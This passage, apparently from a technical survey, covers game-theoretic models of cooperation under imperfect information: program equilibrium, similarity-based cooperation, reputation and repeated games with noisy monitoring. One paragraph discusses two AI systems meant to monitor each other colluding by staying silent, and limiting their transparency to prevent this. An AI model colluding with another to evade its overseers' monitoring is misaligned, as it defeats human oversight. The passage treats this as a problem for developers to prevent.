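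Cooperation fails when programs know almost nothing about each other. Each of the eight programs on the list then has a probability of about 12.5%. FairBot would cooperate with three of them, which have a total probability of about 37.5%, so with a caution of 0.5 or more it defects against everyone. With a caution of 0.2, it would cooperate with everyone, including defectors.

The cause of the threshold at 0.48 is less obvious, but it follows from the definitions of the maps. Just below the threshold, two TitForTatBots would cooperate with each other. If one player switched to FairBot, TitForTatBot would still cooperate, but FairBot would defect because it would assign slightly less than 80% probability to facing a program it should cooperate with. The player who switched would get 3 instead of 2. At a transparency of about 0.473, that probability reaches 80% and FairBot cooperates, so switching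 no longer raises the player's payoff. FairBot, which nobody can exploit under full transparency, can therefore exploit others when it is uncertain which program it faces.

The theorem about undetectable deviations can't explain these thresholds, because with the behavioural maps, every deviation changes the belief that the other program receives whenever transparency is above zero. Below the threshold, that difference is too small to change what the other program does.

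This points to a weakness in the experiment. If every program produces a different belief, a program could cooperate only on receiving exactly the belief that its own copy produces, and otherwise defect. Two such programs would cooperate fully at any transparency above zero. The list contains no such program, because all eight take their beliefs at face value. The thresholds therefore measure how much transparency programs of this kind need, and not how much cooperation needs in general. (In practice, small random errors in the beliefs would break a rule that demands an exact match, but the model has no such errors.)

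The results also depend on an assumption about FairBot. Its behaviour towards two of the other programs depends on whether it can prove, within its length limit, that another program's search has failed. Nobody knows whether such short proofs exist, and Duclaux and colleagues assume they don't. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but no longer at a single threshold. The choice of programs matters less under full transparency, where the researchers tried three other lists. All the populations reached full cooperation with two of the lists, and 97.5% did so with the third, which added two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one named opponent.

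The aim of this recent preprint is to prevent cooperation in some settings. For example, a developer may want two AI systems to check and report on each other, but both systems may do better by keeping quiet. Cooperation between them is then collusion, and the developer could stop it if they could keep the systems' transparency to each other below the threshold. But this works only if the systems interpret what they know about each other as simply as these programs do.

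### Seeing only how similar the other program is

A program may receive much less information than a probability for every possible opponent. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and their colleagues give each program a single noisy number that measures how different the two programs are. The number might come from a mediator who compares the programs, or the agents might infer it from being built on the same code.

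In the simplest version, each player chooses a threshold, and his program cooperates if the difference it observes between the two programs is no greater than that threshold. The true difference is the distance between the two thresholds. Each program observes this distance plus its own random error, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, the true difference is 0 and the observed difference never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate and get 2. Suppose Row lowers his threshold to 0.9, which makes the true difference 0.1. Row's program then cooperates if its error is at most 0.8, and Column's if its error is at most 0.9. Row's change affects his own cooperation in two ways, by making his program stricter and by making the two programs less alike.

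| Row's threshold, when Column's is 1 | Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 1.70 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.90 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 70% | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Row can't gain by raising or lowering his threshold, so full cooperation is an equilibrium even though neither program observes the true difference. When Row cheats a little, Column's cooperation falls by half as much as Row's, and a fall one third as large as Row's would be enough to deter him. If the benefit of cooperation were less than twice its cost, a player would always gain from a small cut in the threshold, and there would be no cooperation in equilibrium.

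There are other equilibria. Both players can choose any common threshold between 0 and 1. If both choose 0.3, for example, they cooperate 30% of the time. With thresholds of 0 or below, both defect.

The size of the error makes no difference in this model. If the error ranged from 0 to 10 instead, thresholds of 10 would support full cooperation in the same way. The shape of the error's distribution matters much more.

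### Why normally distributed noise can halve cooperation

Suppose the error is normally distributed around 0, and the benefit of cooperation is exactly twice its cost. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in equilibrium both players choose the same threshold, and that it can't be above 0, the most likely error. The error is at or below 0 half the time, so each player cooperates at most half the time.

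To see why, suppose both have a threshold of *t* and Row lowers his by a small amount *d*. Column stops cooperating when his error falls between *t* − *d* and *t*. Row stops cooperating when his error falls between *t* − 2*d* and *t*, a band twice as wide. Row saves 1 each time he stops cooperating and loses 2 each time Column does. Cheating is therefore unprofitable only if errors are at least as likely to fall in the upper half of Row's band, from *t* − *d* to *t*, as in the lower half.

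Cheating is advantageous if *t* is above the peak of the distribution, because small enough errors are then more common in the lower half. It isn't advantageous if *t* is at or below the peak, because errors then become more common towards *t*.

With exact observation, two programs with thresholds of 0 would cooperate fully, because any change by either player would show up as a difference above 0. With normally distributed error, however small, they cooperate at most half the time. Reducing the noise doesn't raise this limit, because a player can reduce his deviation in the same proportion. Bagwell found a similar sudden loss, but more cooperation remains here.

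The loss is much smaller if cooperation is more valuable. When the benefit is *G* times the cost, errors in the lower half of Row's band can be up to *G* − 1 times as common as errors in the upper half before cheating is worthwhile. Applying this condition to all possible deviations gives the following limits for normal noise.

| Benefit as a multiple of cost | Highest threshold, in standard deviations | Most often that each player cooperates |
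|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 1.3 | 90% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 96% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99% |

With the payoffs used so far, where the benefit is three times the cost, normally distributed noise lowers each player's best equilibrium payoff only from 2 to about 1.91. Full cooperation is impossible at any ratio of benefit to cost, because a normally distributed error has no upper limit. A program would always cooperate only if its threshold were infinite, and then it would also cooperate with defectors.

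In a variant that the paper considers, each player can try to fake similarity by making the observed difference zero, and the attempt succeeds with probability *m*. Suppose the other errors again range from 0 to 1, both players have thresholds of 1, and a successful fake makes Column's program cooperate with any program. A program that always defects then gets 3*m*, while honest play gets 2. The players can therefore sustain full cooperation as long as *m* is at most two thirds, which is the same limit as for programs that read each other's code without false alarms.

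### Which deals a similarity measure allows

In their general theorem, Oesterheld and colleagues allow any measure of difference, not just the distance between two thresholds. They find that, with the right measure, programs can support any deal they could support with full access to each other's code. It is enough for the measure to be 0 if both players submit the programs for the agreed deal and 1 otherwise, with the agreed programs punishing whenever they receive a 1.

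Such a measure needn't have much to do with similarity. It could support a deal in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates only two thirds of the time, by assigning 0 to Row's and Column's programs, even though they differ, and 1 to two copies of Row's program. Whoever designed that measure would in effect have chosen the deal for the players.

More natural measures narrow the range. The paper proves a second theorem for symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma used here. The measure must treat the players alike and never rate a program as closer to a different program than to a copy of itself. A player must also be able to look as different as possible while playing whatever he likes. Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff unless another equilibrium is better for both. A player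 who got less than the other could usually do better by copying the other's program.

This is an advantage over full transparency, where the players can have trouble agreeing on one of many possible deals. But the players also have to be equally prone to errors. Suppose Row always sees correctly that he faces a copy, while Column occasionally sees a difference that isn't there. Column then defects a little more often than Row and earns more, even though his information is worse. Row can't stop this by switching to a stricter program, because Column's program would detect a real difference and defect.

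### Whether learning finds these equilibria

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They made the prisoner's dilemma harder by turning cooperation and defection into two complicated functions that the networks had to approximate. Each player got −1 if both cooperated fully and −5 if both defected. Each network had about 9,000 parameters and received a noisy measure of how much the two networks' outputs differed.

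The networks took turns adjusting to earn more against each other's current version. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating only with similar programs is worthwhile if the other program does the same, but a random network almost never does, so neither network would have gained by doing so first.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against a copy of itself and against random networks. Each network learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect when it was large. The two networks then trained against each other as before. In 26 runs they settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average,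 in line with the theorem about equal payoffs.

This is good evidence that learning can preserve some cooperation once it exists, but weaker evidence that self-interested training would produce it. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then quickly lost some of that cooperation when they began training against each other. The researchers also tried an algorithm called LOLA, which updates each network based partly on how the other will learn. LOLA sometimes produced cooperation without the first stage, but often failed when the researchers changed only the random starting point.

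Another weakness of the first stage is that random networks are easier to tell apart from a copy than the slightly different network a skilled cheat would submit. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may therefore learn to cooperate with programs that are too different from them. The measure was also hard to evade because it compared the networks on the same 50 inputs that determined the payoffs. If it had used separate test inputs, a network could have looked similar in the tests and defected in the game.

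### Choosing what to disclose

In these models, a designer or the environment determines what each program learns. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) lets the players decide. Each player's program can reveal private facts, such as the player's military strength, and can make this depend on what the other player's program is committed to do.

In one of their examples, with numbers added here, two countries dispute a territory worth 100. Each would lose 10 by going to war. Country B wins 70% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, so a strong B expects 60 from war and a weak B expects 20. Country A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is strong. A offers only 20, because a weak B will accept that and A would rather risk a war than give up 60 whether B is strong or weak. If B is strong, it refuses and they fight.

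B could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Suppose B would lose another 30 if A attacked there. Once A knew everything, it could offer a strong B just 60 and attack the weak point anyway, leaving B with 30. B therefore keeps the inspectors out, even though proof of its strength could have prevented the war.

A conditional program solves this problem. B's program admits the inspectors only if A's program commits A to offering a strong B 70 and leaving the weak point alone. B then gets 70 instead of 60, and A keeps 30 instead of the 20 it would expect from war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure if the others punished them without revealing their own information. These outcomes include ones that no other arrangement could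 improve for everyone. Secrecy matters because a punishment may work only if the player who broke the deal doesn't know what the others know.

The theorem assumes that the programs observe each other's commitments exactly. If A's program might be a sham, B risks losing 30 to gain 10, so B should admit the inspectors only if it is at least 75% sure that the commitment is real. B can still defect or go to war after discovering a sham, but A will still know where the weak point is.

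## Reputation in place of commitment

Country B's program works only if A can bind itself and B can check that it has. Many players can't bind themselves or check whether others have, but they deal with one partner after another and leave a record of how they behaved, and a good record can be worth almost as much as a commitment.

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) explains this with a firm that serves a new customer each period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer chooses a custom or a standard product. The firm's payoff is listed first.

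| | Customer buys custom | Customer buys standard |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A customer buys the custom product only if she thinks the firm is at least 50% likely to choose high effort. A firm that could commit to high effort would get a payoff of 2, but in a single encounter without commitment, it chooses low effort and gets 1.

Suppose customers can't see the firm's effort, only a public record of good and bad signals, such as reviews. High effort produces a good signal 90% of the time and low effort 30% of the time. Even if everyone knows the firm wants to maximise its profit, customers can encourage high effort by buying the standard product after bad signals. Low effort saves the firm 1 and makes a bad signal 60 percentage points more likely, so each bad signal must cost the firm at least 1/0.6, or 1.67. A firm that always makes high effort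 still gets a bad signal 10% of the time, which costs it 0.17 per period on average. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) gives a formula that puts the most a patient firm can earn at 1.83. The firm may also earn only 1, because customers who always expect low effort are never proved wrong.

### Imitating a committed firm

Now suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is a commitment type, which makes high effort in every period whatever happens. Otherwise the firm is normal and chooses whatever pays best. A normal firm can imitate the commitment type.

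If customers could see effort exactly, the imitation would work within a few periods. A customer who buys the standard product thinks high effort is at most 50% likely. If the firm then exerts high effort, the probability customers assign to its being committed at least doubles. After six such periods, that probability has risen from 1% to at least 64%, and customers buy the custom product from then on.

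With noisy signals, a single period proves much less. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, measured how much customers can be surprised using relative entropy. If good signals really occur with probability *p* and customers expect them with probability *s*, the relative entropy is

*p* ln(*p*/*s*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*))

This is zero if the customers' forecast is right and grows as the forecast gets worse.

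Customers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is committed to high effort, so the probability they assign to any sequence of signals is at least 1% of its probability under constant high effort. If the firm does make high effort every time, the true probability of the sequence is therefore at most 100 times the customers' forecast. The logarithm of that ratio is at most ln 100, or about 4.605, which is minus the logarithm of the prior. It is also the sum of the logarithms of the ratios for each period, and each period adds its relative entropy on average. The expected total relative entropy therefore can't exceed 4.605, however many periods there are.

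A customer who buys the standard product thinks high effort is at most 50% likely, so she expects a good signal at most 60% of the time. The true rate is 90%, and the relative entropy is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226

Dividing 4.605 by 0.226 gives about 20, so customers buy the standard product in at most 20 periods on average. If high effort produces good signals only 60% of the time and low effort 40%, a doubtful customer expects good signals 50% of the time. The relative entropy is then 0.020, and the limit rises to about 229 periods.

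The firm loses 2 in each of those periods. How much that matters depends on its discount factor, δ, the value today of a payoff of 1 next period.

| Good signals after high and low effort | Most the firm can earn without a reputation | Guaranteed with one, δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 | δ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.95 |

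These guarantees hold in every Nash equilibrium because a normal firm can always imitate the committed one, whether or not it does so. Mailath and Samuelson point out that noise lowers the guarantee at any given level of patience, but also lowers what the firm could earn without a reputation, so a patient firm may gain more from a reputation when signals are poor.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had proved the general result in 1992 by a different method. Suppose customers give any positive probability to the firm being a type committed to a particular action, and no other behaviour by the firm would produce the same distribution of signals. Then as the firm becomes more patient, its lowest equilibrium payoff rises to at least what it would get if customers knew it was committed to that action. Customers may also suspect that the firm is committed to some other strategy, but the guarantee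 depends only on the probability they give to the type the firm imitates.

A firm can sometimes do even better by imitating a type that randomises. Customers would still buy the custom product from a firm that chooses high effort two thirds of the time, and that firm would earn an average of 2.33. But customers need longer to distinguish a frequency of two thirds from one half. With a prior of 1% and publicly visible effort, the limit is 81 periods, compared with six for constant high effort.

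In Bagwell's one-shot game, a few unusual leaders protect the first mover's advantage only if they are more common than signal errors. Here a prior of 1% is enough even when signals are wrong 40% of the time, because customers see many signals instead of one.

### What the record has to reveal

The condition that no other behaviour produces the same signals often fails when customers can choose not to buy. Suppose a customer first decides whether to buy, and both sides get 0 if she doesn't. If she does, high effort by the firm gives each side 1, while low effort gives the firm 2 and her -1. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the firm is committed to high effort, and that customers expect a normal firm to make low effort. Buying would then lose her 0.98 on average, so she doesn't buy. The next customer therefore learns nothing about the firm and doesn't buy either. Mailath and Samuelson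 note that this is an equilibrium however patient the firm is.

Other records contain plenty of information but leave out what matters. An insurer might want a reputation for paying valid claims and rejecting false ones. If the public sees only that it pays 80% of claims, its record looks the same as that of an insurer that chooses which 80% to pay at random. Luo and Wolitzky (2025) study reputations when the long-lived player has private information, such as whether a claim is valid. Deb and Ishii (2025) find that uncertainty about how to interpret the signals undermines reputations. The same signal may indicate good behaviour in one situation and bad behaviour in another. A low number of complaints, for instance, could mean that customers are happy or that the firm has made complaining difficult.

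Vong (2026), in the recent preprint *The fragility of reputation effects*, states a more radical theorem. If customers overestimate, however slightly, how often a committed firm gets good signals, a very patient firm can earn no more than it could without a reputation, which is 1.83 here. For example, customers might expect a committed firm to get good signals 91% of the time, when constant high effort produces only 90%. Since no firm can reach 91%, a long enough record will persuade them that this one isn't committed.

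Gossner's method gives a different answer. The error raises the permitted surprise in each period by only 0.0006, the relative entropy between 90% and 91%. A period in which a customer buys the standard product still uses up at least 0.226. In the long run, customers can therefore buy the standard product in about one period in 380, and a patient firm that always makes high effort gets at least 1.99. Customers become almost certain that the firm is normal, but if they then expect low effort from it, a run of good signals soon makes them reconsider.

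This calculation contradicts the theorem. The mistake seems to be the claim, in one step of the proof, that a normal firm can't get more than 1.83 if its customers' choices are nearly optimal against it in almost all periods. Customers' choices also have that property in Fudenberg and Levine's model, yet a patient firm gets more than 1.83 there. Errors about the standard still lower the firm's guarantee, and larger errors lower it more. If customers expect 95% good signals from a committed firm, the guarantee falls to 1.82, and at 99% it falls below 1, which the firm can always get from low effort.

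Vong's other theorem is consistent with Gossner's method. If the firm can reach the standard customers have in mind, it can build a reputation by meeting it, even if no committed firm really behaves that way.

### Why a reputation wears out

The guarantee covers the firm's average payoff, calculated at the start. Cripps and colleagues showed that a normal firm can't keep such a reputation forever under noisy monitoring. If the signals have full support and identify the firm's action, customers of a normal firm almost surely learn eventually that it is normal.

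Suppose customers never learned whether the firm was normal or committed. A normal firm's signals would eventually have to look the same as a committed firm's, since otherwise customers would learn to tell them apart. Customers would therefore expect high effort from both and buy the custom product whatever the latest signal was. But a normal firm whose customers ignore the latest signal gets 3 from low effort and only 2 from high effort, so it would stop choosing high effort.

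Bagwell's leader had the same temptation, but his follower ignored the signal from the beginning. Here customers start to ignore individual signals only once they have a settled opinion. If they are 99.9% sure that the firm is committed, one bad signal lowers that to 99.3%, even if they think a normal firm would certainly have made low effort. A single lapse therefore does little harm to the firm's reputation, but the harm from repeated lapses accumulates. If customers could see effort exactly, one lapse would reveal that the firm was normal, so the risk of exposure could deter lapses and its reputation could last forever.

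The result is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's because they fix the prior and then ask how patient the firm must be, while Cripps and colleagues fix the firm's patience and let time pass. At δ = 0.99, a prior of 1% guarantees the firm 1.59. Once customers put the chance that the firm is committed at one in a million, the same calculation gives only the 1 that the firm can always get.

Early customers of a normal firm can thus get better service than late ones. An outsider can't assume that a firm with a long history still has the incentives it had at the beginning.

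(The result requires customers to have a single best reply to the committed firm. A reputation for making high effort exactly half the time can last, because customers are then indifferent between the two products.)

### When the wish to look honest stops trade

In the models so far, a firm improves its record by serving its customers well. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, built a model in which the wish to look good destroys all the gains from trade. In their example, a mechanic knows whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up, but the motorist doesn't.

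In this version of the example, with numbers added for illustration, each of the two repairs is needed half the time. The motorist gets 1 from the right repair, -2 from the wrong one, and 0 from staying away. Dishonest mechanics always replace the engine, so a motorist who hires one loses 0.5 on average. An honest mechanic wants what is best for the motorist but also wants future business. If she always does the right repair, motorists should hire her unless they think the probability that she is dishonest is above 2/3.

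An honest mechanic replaces half of engines and a dishonest one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that a mechanic is dishonest. If motorists think there is a 60% chance that she is dishonest, one replacement raises it to 75% and nobody hires her again. An honest mechanic who cares enough about the future will therefore do a tune-up even when the car needs an engine. But then she also does the wrong repair half the time, and motorists lose 0.5 on average whether or not she is honest. So they won't hire her even when they think the chance is only 60%.

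As a result, the level of suspicion that keeps motorists away falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The same reasoning applies just below 1/2, so the level falls to 1/3, then to 1/5, and so on, with the odds halving at each step. After eight steps, even a 1% suspicion keeps motorists away, so an honest mechanic never gets the chance to prove she is honest.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 10*, calls this pandering, because reputation makes people work hard at the wrong thing. According to Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, the problem arises when the short-lived players can refuse to take part and anything that would make them want to take part may also look like bad behaviour. The firm in the earlier example avoids the problem because its customers always buy something and high effort improves its record. Ely and colleagues add that reputation need not be bad if mechanics committed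 to the right repair are common enough. Such mechanics continue to replace engines when necessary, which gives motorists a reason to keep hiring mechanics.

Ely and Välimäki also found that the loss is avoidable when everyone has long-run objectives. A motorist with a fleet of cars might accept a loss on one repair to find out whether the mechanic is honest, because he could use that knowledge for later repairs. A motorist who comes only once would bear the loss while others got the benefit.

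*Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* examines the mechanic's problem when motorists see only recent periods. Trade still collapses if memory is long, because motorists stop hiring the mechanic after a bad signal, and later motorists stay away because they see he has had no business. With a short memory, trade continues, but only because motorists never learn enough to change their decisions. No intermediate length lets them learn something useful without tempting the mechanic to pander.

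Relationships that can end early create another difficulty. In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024), a long-lived player is guaranteed its commitment payoff only if it cares enough about the future to behave well when good behaviour brings the greatest possible reward, and if the short-lived players believe that it will build a reputation whenever it has an incentive to.

### When the committed player chose its commitment

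Fudenberg and Levine assume that some players are committed. In *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) ask what happens if those players choose what to commit to. They use the chain store game, in which a store faces a different potential rival in each of several markets, one after another.

Suppose a rival gets 0 by staying out, 0.5 by entering if the store accommodates it, and −0.5 by entering if the store fights. The store gets 2 if the rival stays out, 0 if it accommodates and −1 if it fights. In the last market the store has no reason to fight, so the rival enters. Fighting in the market before that can't change this, so the rival enters there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market. Reinhard Selten called this a paradox, because one would expect a store with many markets to fight early. David Kreps and Robert Wilson resolved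 it in 1982 by adding a small chance that the store is bound to fight. An ordinary store can exploit that chance to keep rivals out until near the end.

Adolph and Wolfstetter kept the small chance, say 10%, that the store can bind itself, but let such a store choose its plan for every market in advance. Everyone sees a slightly noisy signal of the plan. In the only sequential equilibrium outcome, every rival enters and the store never fights.

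As in Bagwell's game, rivals attribute any unexpected signal to error. The signal also doesn't help them identify a store that can bind itself, because an ordinary store announces the same plan. In the last market where the store plans to fight, fighting is worthwhile only if it keeps that market's rival out, since rivals will enter all the later markets anyway. But an ordinary store would have copied the plan up to that point, so the rival still sees just a 10% chance of a fight, expects 0.4 from entering, and enters. A store that can bind itself would therefore have done better to plan to accommodate in that market, which rules out any plan that includes a fight.

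So a reputation for toughness depends on rivals suspecting that some stores would fight even if a calculating store would not have chosen to commit to fighting. Rivals have that suspicion in Kreps and Wilson's model but not in Adolph and Wolfstetter's. Adolph and Wolfstetter also exclude random plans, which they acknowledge might restore the value of commitment, as such plans can in Bagwell's game.

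Levine and Martinelli (1998), in *Reputation with noisy precommitment*, reached a more favourable conclusion about noise. In their model, a long-lived player commits to one action at the start, then faces a series of short-lived players who see a noisy signal of it. Bagwell's problem returns if everyone expects the long-lived player to act as a Stackelberg leader, even though the noise fades over time. They found that the problem disappears if the leader sometimes chooses another action by mistake and the signal is informative enough.

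A chance of mistakes supports commitment better here than in a one-shot game, where mistakes had to be more common than errors in the signal. Suppose leaders in Bagwell's game play C by mistake once in a thousand times, and followers see a series of independent signals that are each wrong 10% of the time. A follower who expects S should ignore one c signal, or even three. But each c signal multiplies the odds of C by nine, so once c signals outnumber s signals by four, he should respond with C. A leader who deliberately plays C will soon produce such a record. Since real players do make occasional mistakes, noise in a long series of signals undermines commitment less than Adolph and Wolfstetter's result suggests, though their model differs in other ways too.

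### New players behind an old record

Reputations wear out because customers eventually learn what kind of firm they face. Cripps and colleagues suggested that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing the uncertainty. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, let a new long-lived player occasionally replace the old one without anyone noticing. They found lower bounds on the long-lived player's payoff at the start and after any history. With a rich enough set of commitment types, both bounds approach the Stackelberg payoff as players become more patient and replacements rarer at suitable rates.

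Suppose a new owner takes over the firm with probability λ in each period, and that 1% of new owners are committed to high effort. However bad the firm's record is, a committed owner may have just arrived, so customers never put the chance that the firm is committed below 0.01λ. An owner who starts making high effort can therefore always rebuild the firm's reputation. But customers must also allow for a later change of owner, which raises the entropy bound on their surprise by about λ in each period.

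The next table assumes that good signals occur 90% of the time after high effort and 30% after low effort, and that an owner discounts the future only because someone may replace her.

| Chance of a new owner in each period | Guaranteed payoff after any history |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 |
| 0.1% | 1.89 |
| 0.01% | 1.99 |

Frequent changes hurt an owner because customers learn less from old signals and she has less time to benefit from a reputation once she has built it. Very rare changes do little harm to a patient owner, because recovery time depends only on the logarithm of λ.

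An owner who is about to retire has no future sales to protect, so she would normally stop making an effort. But if she can sell the firm's name, and its price depends on the firm's record, she has a reason to maintain a good record until she leaves. *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) studies how a market for firms' names affects owners' incentives over their working lives.

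A similar problem arises when the operator of an AI agent can change its model or instructions under the same name. If changes happen at random, customers can treat them like changes of owner. But an operator might build a good record with a careful model and then switch to a cheaper one just when customers trust the name most. The operator is then the long-lived player, and switching to the cheaper model counts as low effort. The record is evidence about how the operator behaves, and a customer who reads it as evidence about the current model will trust the name too much.

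## Repeated cooperation with faulty records

A customer who buys only once can't punish a firm for cheating her. When the same two people meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for cheating, and this can sustain cooperation even if both are known to be selfish. But if their record of the past contains errors, they will sometimes punish each other when nobody has cheated.

Suppose Row and Column repeat the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.95. After each round, both see the same signal, which is either good or bad. If both cooperated, the signal is bad with probability *f* = 5%. If one defected, it is good with probability *m* = 20%. The signal doesn't show who defected, and the players learn nothing else about each other's moves.

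### The cost of punishing by mistake

The harshest plan is to cooperate until the first bad signal and then defect forever. In each round the players get 2, and with probability 0.95 the signal is good and they carry on. Their average payoff per round, *V*, therefore satisfies

*V* = 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.95 × *V*

which gives *V* = 1.03. The plan is stable, because a defector gains 1 now and very probably loses all future cooperation. But the first false alarm comes after 20 rounds on average, and it costs the players nearly half of what they could have had.

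As with the firm's reviews, a milder punishment is enough if each bad signal costs the players more than cheating gains them on average. Defecting gains 1 and raises the chance of a bad signal from *f* to 1 − *m*, so the cost to each player, *L*, valued today, must satisfy

(1 − *m* − *f*)*L* ≥ 1

With these error rates, *L* has to be at least 1.33. Players who cooperate still suffer this loss with probability *f* in each round, so their average payoff is

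2 − *fL* = 2 − *f*/(1 − *m* − *f*) = 1.93

One round of mutual defection lowers each player's payoff by 1.84, which is more than enough to deter defection. The players can therefore toss a weighted coin that both can see after each bad signal, defecting for one round with probability 73% and otherwise ignoring the signal. If they defected for one round after every bad signal, they would still average 1.91.

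This scheme does at least as well as any other that treats the players alike and has both cooperate whenever they aren't punishing. A good signal can't raise future payoffs above the best the players can achieve, so the incentive to cooperate has to come from lower payoffs after a bad signal. The calculation also assumes that players respond only to the public record.

| False alarms | Missed breaches | Payoff with permanent punishment | Payoff with the mildest sufficient punishment |
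|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 1.68 | 1.99 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.03 | 1.93 |
| 5% | 50% | 1.03 | 1.89 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.42 | 1.73 |

The loss of *f*/(1 − *m* − *f*) equals the leader's loss in Bagwell's game, in the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome. In both games, a player can gain 1 by deviating, and the response that deters this sometimes falls on a player who did not deviate.

Patience doesn't reduce this loss. The mild scheme works only if the players' discount factor is at least 0.41, and above that they get 1.93 however patient they are. With permanent punishment, more patient players do worse because they give more weight to the periods after the first false alarm. At a discount factor of 0.99, their average payoff falls to 0.34.

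In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter constructed equilibria in which a bad public signal triggers punishment, as Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber recall in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). The method of treating future payoffs as a reward or penalty attached to each signal comes from a 1990 paper by Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti.

Players can do better if the public record shows separately how each of them seems to have behaved. They can then keep a running balance in which a bad signal against Row counts in Column's favour, and a bad signal against Column counts in Row's. False alarms on the two sides mostly cancel, so the players need to act only when the balance gets large. Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that, with signals that identify behaviour well enough, sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to full cooperation.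 But they approach it only slowly as their patience increases. *Rate of Convergence in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that under full-support noise the shortfall from full cooperation generally can't shrink faster than the square root of one minus the discount factor. Halving the shortfall would therefore mean raising a discount factor of 0.95 to at least 0.9875. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) also derives a limit on how strongly any scheme can motivate players, which depends on their patience, the precision of the signals and how much payoffs vary during play.

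### When each player has a private record

Now suppose each player sees only his own signal of what the other did. The error rates are the same, and the errors are independent. Both players plan to cooperate, but to punish after a bad signal. In the first round, Row sees a bad signal.

Like Bagwell's follower, Row attributes the signal to error. Column has probably seen a good signal and is about to cooperate again. If Row punishes him, Column will probably notice and retaliate, whereas if Row does nothing, cooperation will probably continue, so Row ignores the signal. But if Column can predict this, he can defect in the first round without being punished.

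If the signal were public, Row would be just as sure that it was a false alarm. But Column would have seen it too and would be about to defect, so Row's best reply would be to defect as well. A public signal works by coordinating what both players do next, even when neither believes it. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, explain that with private signals of this kind, any equilibrium with some cooperation must involve randomising.

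They describe two ways to sustain cooperation. In the first, each player starts by choosing at random between always defecting and cooperating until the first bad signal. A bad signal is then evidence that the other player is a defector, so punishing makes sense. The probabilities have to be right after every history, which becomes difficult when players are patient.

The second approach, which Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki developed in 2002, makes beliefs irrelevant. Each player randomises so that the other is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and therefore doesn't need to work out what the other has seen. Suppose Column cooperates with probability *p* after a good signal and *q* after a bad one. If Row cooperates, he gives up 1 now and raises the chance of a good signal from 20% to 95%. Column's cooperation is worth 3 to him in the next round, so he is indifferent if

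1 = 0.95 × 0.75 × 3 × (*p* − *q*)

This gives a difference of 0.47, so Column can always cooperate after a good signal and cooperate 53% of the time after a bad one. If both players do this and start by cooperating, each averages 1.93, as much as the best symmetric scheme gives them when the signal is public.

This equilibrium, like Bagwell's mixed equilibrium, depends on indifferent players keeping to exact probabilities. In *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (2017), Heller shows that small changes in how potential opponents behave can upset equilibria of this kind, and that essentially none of them is evolutionarily stable.

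The folk theorem for repeated games allows much the same range of payoffs as Tennenholtz's for programs, provided the players are patient enough. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) proves that this holds for two players with private signals, apart from exceptional cases, if each player can receive enough different signals. The players don't need to communicate or see a shared coin toss. An earlier paper, *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012), allowed them to exchange messages that did not directly affect payoffs.

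The 2022 theorem disproves any general claim that private records make cooperation impossible. It is much less informative about whether cooperation will happen, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium and the strategies that support cooperation can be very complicated.

### What people do when signals are wrong

Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's intended move. In the main version, it did so with probability 1/8. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but they saw only the other player's final move, not the intended one. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8.

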